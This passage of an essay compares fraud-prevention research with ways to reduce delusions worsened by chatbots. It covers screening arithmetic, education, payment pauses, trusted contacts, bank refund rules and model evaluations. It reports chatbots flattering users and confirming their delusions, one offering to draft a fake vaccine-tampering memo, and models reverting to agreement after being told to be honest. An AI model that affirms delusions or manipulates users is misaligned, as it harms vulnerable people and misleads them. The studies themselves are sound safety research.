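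A scam questionnaire is less useful for explaining where the story came from, because it wouldn't normally cover belief in reincarnation. Small had long been interested in New Age ideas and believed in past lives, so the chatbot's claims built on something she already accepted. She insists that she never asked for role play, but we have only her word for this because the quoted transcripts mainly cover the meetings. The chatbot had also spent months helping her write fiction, and it may simply have continued doing so.

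Small also checked the claims, but with the chatbot, which kept confirming them. A fraud victim who calls the number on a fake bank letter makes the same mistake. The beach was a real test, and the claims failed it, but she kept believing them for another 27 days because the chatbot offered an explanation. She gave up the belief after the second failure, so it may not strictly count as a delusion.

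Bond mentions no money lost, so a fraud survey would not have recorded Small's case. Small was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI itself criticised for being too sycophantic. No fraud checklist includes which chatbot a person uses or how many hours a day they use it. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulations, the choice of chatbot predicted unsafe replies better than anything else tested. OpenAI could have seen Small's ten hours a day of use more easily than her friends could.

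## Choosing between screening users and changing chatbots

One way to reduce harm from chatbots is to find and help the users most at risk, and another is to make the chatbots safer for everybody. Screening is less efficient than it sounds. Some users clearly run a higher risk than others, but the worst outcomes are so rare that almost everyone a screen picked out would have been fine without it.

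### What a screen would find

Suppose a health system has 1,000,000 patients, and chatbot use makes psychosis worse in 130 of them, about the rate in the Vanderbilt hospital records. A questionnaire flags 28% of all patients, the share of young chatbot users who scored as at elevated risk in Buck and Maheux's survey. It catches 60% of the cases, which is a guess. The right-hand column shows the result if cases are ten times as common.

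| | 130 cases | 1,300 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients flagged | 280,000 | 280,000 |
| Cases among them | 78 | 780 |
| Chance that a flagged patient is a case | 1 in 3,590 | 1 in 359 |
| Cases missed | 52 | 520 |
| Chance that an unflagged patient is a case | 1 in 13,846 | 1 in 1,385 |

Flagged patients run nearly four times the risk of the others, so the questionnaire does detect a real risk factor. But it flags 280,000 patients to find 78 of the 130 cases, and the other 279,922 are false alarms. For one flagged patient in ten to be a real case, it would have to find the same 78 cases while flagging only 780 people, which means wrongly flagging about one unaffected patient in 1,400. No trait in the fraud research distinguishes people anywhere near that accurately.

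The questionnaire could still help decide where to spend a limited budget. Suppose a ten-minute talk with a nurse prevents a quarter of cases, and there is money for 280,000 talks. Giving them to flagged patients would prevent about 20 cases, compared with about nine if patients were picked at random. Even with flagged patients, preventing one case would take about 2,400 hours of nurses' time.

The true rate is almost certainly higher, because the Vanderbilt search could have missed many cases. If it is ten times as high, preventing a case would take about 240 hours, which may be worth it for a serious illness. But a flagged patient would still have only a 1-in-359 chance of being a case, so it would be wrong to treat them as ill or restrict what they can do.

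### Teaching people to spot persuasion

Education can go to everyone, so it doesn't require screening users. In *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to watch a three-minute video about the tactics of investment fraudsters, read the same information, or do neither. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to invest in two pitches based on real deceptive adverts and in one genuine investment.

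The lesson worked well at first. Average interest in the fraudulent pitches was 5.4 without the lesson, 3.2 after the video and 3.0 after the text. Interest in the genuine investment fell much less. Six months later the effect had disappeared, except among people who got a reminder after three months. Their interest in the fraudulent pitches averaged 5.2, compared with 5.8 in the group that had no lesson. Since nobody was investing real money or talking to a salesman, the effect on actual losses could be smaller.

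Education also did least for the people a screen for cognitive decline might identify. Among the third of participants with the lowest cognitive scores, the reminder had no detectable effect. In this group, people who had only read the text thought they were less likely to lose money on the fraudulent pitches than people who had read nothing. That could be a chance result in a small subgroup, but it is a reason not to rely on sending leaflets to vulnerable people.

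The closest chatbot equivalent is a lesson in how chatbots work. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), people played the part of a language model for about 15 minutes, predicting the next word, imitating example answers, and choosing between replies to earn a higher reward. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Both groups then talked with a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money for no particular cause, or recommended hotels.

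Among the 274 people in the analysis, those who had played the model had 42% lower odds of being persuaded (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.34 to 0.99). In the comparison group, 32.4% agreed to pay the chatbot that had no cause. If the training worked equally well in every scenario, it would cut that share to about 22%.

This is promising but weak evidence. The interval only just excludes no effect, and no real money changed hands. Fan and colleagues tested people straight after the training, so the effect may fade as quickly as that of Burke and colleagues' lesson. People also became more resistant to the charity's request. Neither their knowledge of AI nor their trust in it explained the result, so it isn't clear what they had learned.

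The training may not help much with an ordinary chatbot that praises a user's own idea, because there is no request to refuse. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, feedback on a chatbot's accuracy made students less willing to follow an inaccurate one, but someone developing a private theory usually has no correct answers to check the chatbot against.

### Warnings and pauses at the moment of payment

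Fraud education only helps if people still remember it when a scam arrives, but a bank can warn customers just before they send money. Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023) tested such warnings in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, with 8,958 British adults using a simulated bank app. Each person received three payment requests: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop for sale on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One was fraudulent, and people earned more for paying the genuine requests and refusing the fake one.

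| Version of the app | Made the fraudulent payment | Made the genuine payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Typical warnings, plus buttons to cancel or postpone | 10% | 43% |
| Warnings mainly for risky payments | No clear change | 65% |
| Warnings mainly for risky payments, plus the buttons | 4% | 50% |

Adding messages about how much people stood to lose, or about what other customers do, cut fraudulent payments by only 18%. The messages had stopped working by the third payment, apparently because people had got used to them, but the buttons kept working. Making it easy to back out therefore seems to help more than giving people another reason to worry.

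The lost genuine payments matter more than they appear to in the table, because a third of the requests in the experiment were fraudulent. If the real figure were one in 10,000, then among a million requests the best version of the app would stop 18 frauds that would otherwise have succeeded, and about 70,000 genuine payments. Akesson and colleagues think fewer genuine payments would be lost outside the experiment, where they had told people that some requests might not be legitimate. A customer who postpones a genuine payment can also make it the next day.

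A chatbot could offer similar buttons, for example to end a long session or to send a summary of an idea to a friend. The evidence that these would help is indirect. Fan and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't reliably make them less persuasive, so a plain warning label probably won't do much. A pause is more promising, but the bank's customers already wanted to avoid fraud, whereas someone absorbed in a chatbot may not want to stop.

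### Delays and trusted contacts

Banks and investment firms can also delay a withdrawal or bring in someone else. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) examines US state laws that let brokers and investment advisers hold up a suspicious withdrawal by an older client, typically for 15 to 25 days, and call a "trusted contact". Unlike someone with power of attorney, this person gets no control over the client's money.

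Thirty states had adopted such rules by 2020, at different times, so Carlin and colleagues could compare states that had them with states that didn't yet. Financial professionals' monthly reports of elder financial abuse fell by 3% of a standard deviation within a year of adoption and by 7% within two. Financial crimes against older people also fell in police data, which suggests that the drop was not only due to better-informed advisers filing fewer reports.

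These effects are modest, and because the states adopted both powers together, it's hard to tell which one helped. Alabama's securities regulator told the researchers that nine out of ten cases there involve calling the trusted contact, with the hold as a last resort. The effect was larger where older people were more isolated, as we would expect if the laws provide a guardian that isolated people lack. But the contact may not be trustworthy. In a sample of 1,051 reported cases, 36% involved a suspect from the victim's family.

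A chatbot company could ask users to name a friend for it to contact if, for example, they start talking to the chatbot for ten hours a day. The best argument for this comes from fraud research, where people who discussed a particular offer with somebody were less likely to lose money. There is no comparable study for delusions. It would also be harder to know when to contact the friend. A financial adviser can see that a client is withdrawing $80,000, but a chatbot company may not be able to tell a delusion from a novel the user is writing. Micky Small, for example, was using ChatGPT to write screenplays.

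### Making companies pay

Lessons, warnings and phone calls all depend on the customer's cooperation. Since October 2024, Britain has also required banks to refund most people whom a scammer tricks into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the policy's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. It found no evidence that customers had become more careful, and only 24% of consumers knew about the policy. Banks had strengthened their controls, at an extra cost of £44 million to £56 million a year. Fraud fell most at the firms where rates had been highest.

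The policy applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group, and firms with unusually high fraud rates might have improved anyway. Some fraud may also have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover, such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. Most importantly for chatbots, victims of long-running scams often hadn't reported them by the time of the evaluation, so the 21% is weak evidence about romance-baiting, the scam that most resembles weeks of conversation with a chatbot.

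Still, the British results suggest that a company can reduce harm without its customers changing. The chatbot equivalent is to hold developers responsible for how their models reply, which makes sense only if developers can change those replies.

### How much the chatbot itself matters

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and the later GPT-5. Another language model played a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or psychosis, or pseudoscientific ideas. It had 14 conversations of 20 turns with each version in the ordinary ChatGPT interface, and research assistants graded every reply.

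GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, such as praising the user, raising the emotional stakes or treating a delusion as true. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering with vials. Both suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start of a conversation, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation got worse.

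GPT-5 was far from ideal. It still made nearly one sycophantic remark per turn and flattered the user more often than it disagreed.

A later model did better. *DelusionEval* (2026), which tests models on excerpts from participants' conversations, found behaviour linked to delusions 34.7 percentage points more often in GPT-4o than in GPT-5.4 (95% interval 27.7 to 41.6). GPT-5.4 was also 41.4 points more likely to discourage users from harming themselves or others, though that figure comes from only six participants' conversations.

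But newer models aren't always safer. GPT-4o did 18.4 points worse than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. Stanford researchers tracked known weaknesses of language models and found that nearly half had faded but sycophancy had grown, according to a Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*.

It is also hard to know which version of a chatbot a test applies to. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated their conversations through the API that software developers use, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as it had in the ordinary interface, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better. Two months earlier, GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much bad behaviour as good through the same API, but by the later test good behaviour was more common. A regulator who relied on a single test could easily approve a version that is no longer in use.

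Simulated users are another weakness. Fan and colleagues note that a chatbot asking for money succeeded up to 57% of the time in OpenAI's tests, where another model played the target, compared with the 32.4% they found among people. Kirgis and colleagues' conversations were also much shorter than the ones that worry clinicians, and included no memory of earlier sessions.

Developers could also tell a chatbot to watch for delusions. In 4,200 simulated conversations, Aquilina and colleagues found that models detected a user's distress equally well whether or not the user had a delusion, but often failed to act on it when the user did. Explicit instructions about delusions made the models' replies safer.

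A single instruction to a chatbot may wear off, as a single lesson does in people. In *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, Luthra (2026) told models partway through a conversation to be honest. They disagreed with the simulated user at first, but began agreeing again within a few turns. The same models criticised the claims correctly when shown them outside the conversation. These tests were small and informal, but they suggest that developers should repeat the instruction or train the behaviour into the model.

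None of this shows how many delusions a safer chatbot would prevent, because the tests measure chatbot replies rather than what happens to people. A threefold fall in bad replies may not mean a threefold fall in illness. But a change that reaches everyone doesn't have to be very effective to do better than screening. If it cut each person's risk by 30%, it would prevent 39 of the 130 cases in the example. Help for flagged patients would have to prevent half of the 78 cases among them to match that.

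Safer design has drawbacks too. Kirgis and colleagues cite a New York Times report that users who found GPT-5 colder reacted with a backlash. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep some of the flattery, which is an argument for outside pressure like the British refund rule.

### Objections to singling people out

The case for targeting is that help is limited and should go where it does the most good. Mitra and colleagues designed their vulnerability index partly for this purpose. They suggest that a person's score could come from a questionnaire or from that person's behavior and writing on social media.

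A chatbot company would have even more information about its users. But to screen them, it would have to search private conversations for signs of loneliness, debt or mental illness, which raises a privacy problem. Workers in scam compounds now try to compile lists of vulnerable people by hand, so a leak of the company's list could do great damage. The company might also be tempted to use the list to sell things.

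Companies can avoid some of this by responding to the conversation instead of scoring the person. If a user says strangers are sending them coded messages, a chatbot can decline to confirm it without knowing anything else about the user. Consent given in advance also helps. Carlin and colleagues report that privacy laws used to make it hard for advisers to consult a client's family, even when they suspected fraud, and that trusted contacts partly solved this.

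Stigma is a more serious problem when a screen is so often wrong. In the example, more than 3,500 people would get a worrying label for every real case. A message saying that a company has been checking someone's conversations for mental illness might even harm them by confirming a fear of being watched. Older Americans already face a version of this problem, because an adviser can hold up their money in circumstances where a younger client's would go through. Carlin and colleagues found no sign that advisers had abused this power, but a hold is still annoying for a competent 70-year-old. Offering the same help to everyone in a clinic would avoid labelling anybody.

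A profile of typical victims can also shift blame onto them. Kirgis and colleagues say AI companies tend to dismiss the most extreme cases as individual tragedies, and a known risk factor would make that easier. Warnings can have the same effect. British banks may refuse to refund customers who weren't careful enough, which they judge partly by whether the customer took notice of relevant warnings.

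Researchers still have reason to study who is vulnerable. A company that knows some of its users are prone to psychosis can foresee the harm to them, so it has more responsibility to prevent it.

The objection that profiles miss people is harder to answer. Even fraud victims have no single profile, because the risk factors depend on the scam. A company or clinic that screened only for a history of psychosis would have missed the 17 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients who were in their first episode. A better questionnaire might find some of them, but protecting people nobody has thought to flag requires a safer chatbot.

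### Asking patients about chatbots

Clinicians are better placed than companies to use risk factors. Aquilina and colleagues suggest that clinicians ask, where relevant, whether and how chatbots have responded to a client's unusual beliefs. They think this matters most for spiritual or messianic beliefs, which carried a higher risk in their simulations.

Screening patients who have already come for help avoids most of the objections to screening chatbot users. Their answers are confidential, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes of conversation. The base rate is also likely to be much higher than in the general population. Suppose one in 100 patients at a clinic for first psychotic episodes has a delusion that a chatbot is making worse. If a question flagged 28% of the patients and caught 60% of the cases, one in 47 flagged patients would have such a delusion, compared with one in 3,590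 flagged people in the earlier example.

It would be better still to ask every patient in such a clinic about chatbot use, since the group is small and asking takes little time. A clinician could ask what the chatbot said about the belief, how many hours a day the patient talks to it, and whether they have told anyone else. If clinics recorded the answers from all their patients, including those whose chatbot use seemed harmless, researchers would also get the comparison group that most existing studies lack.
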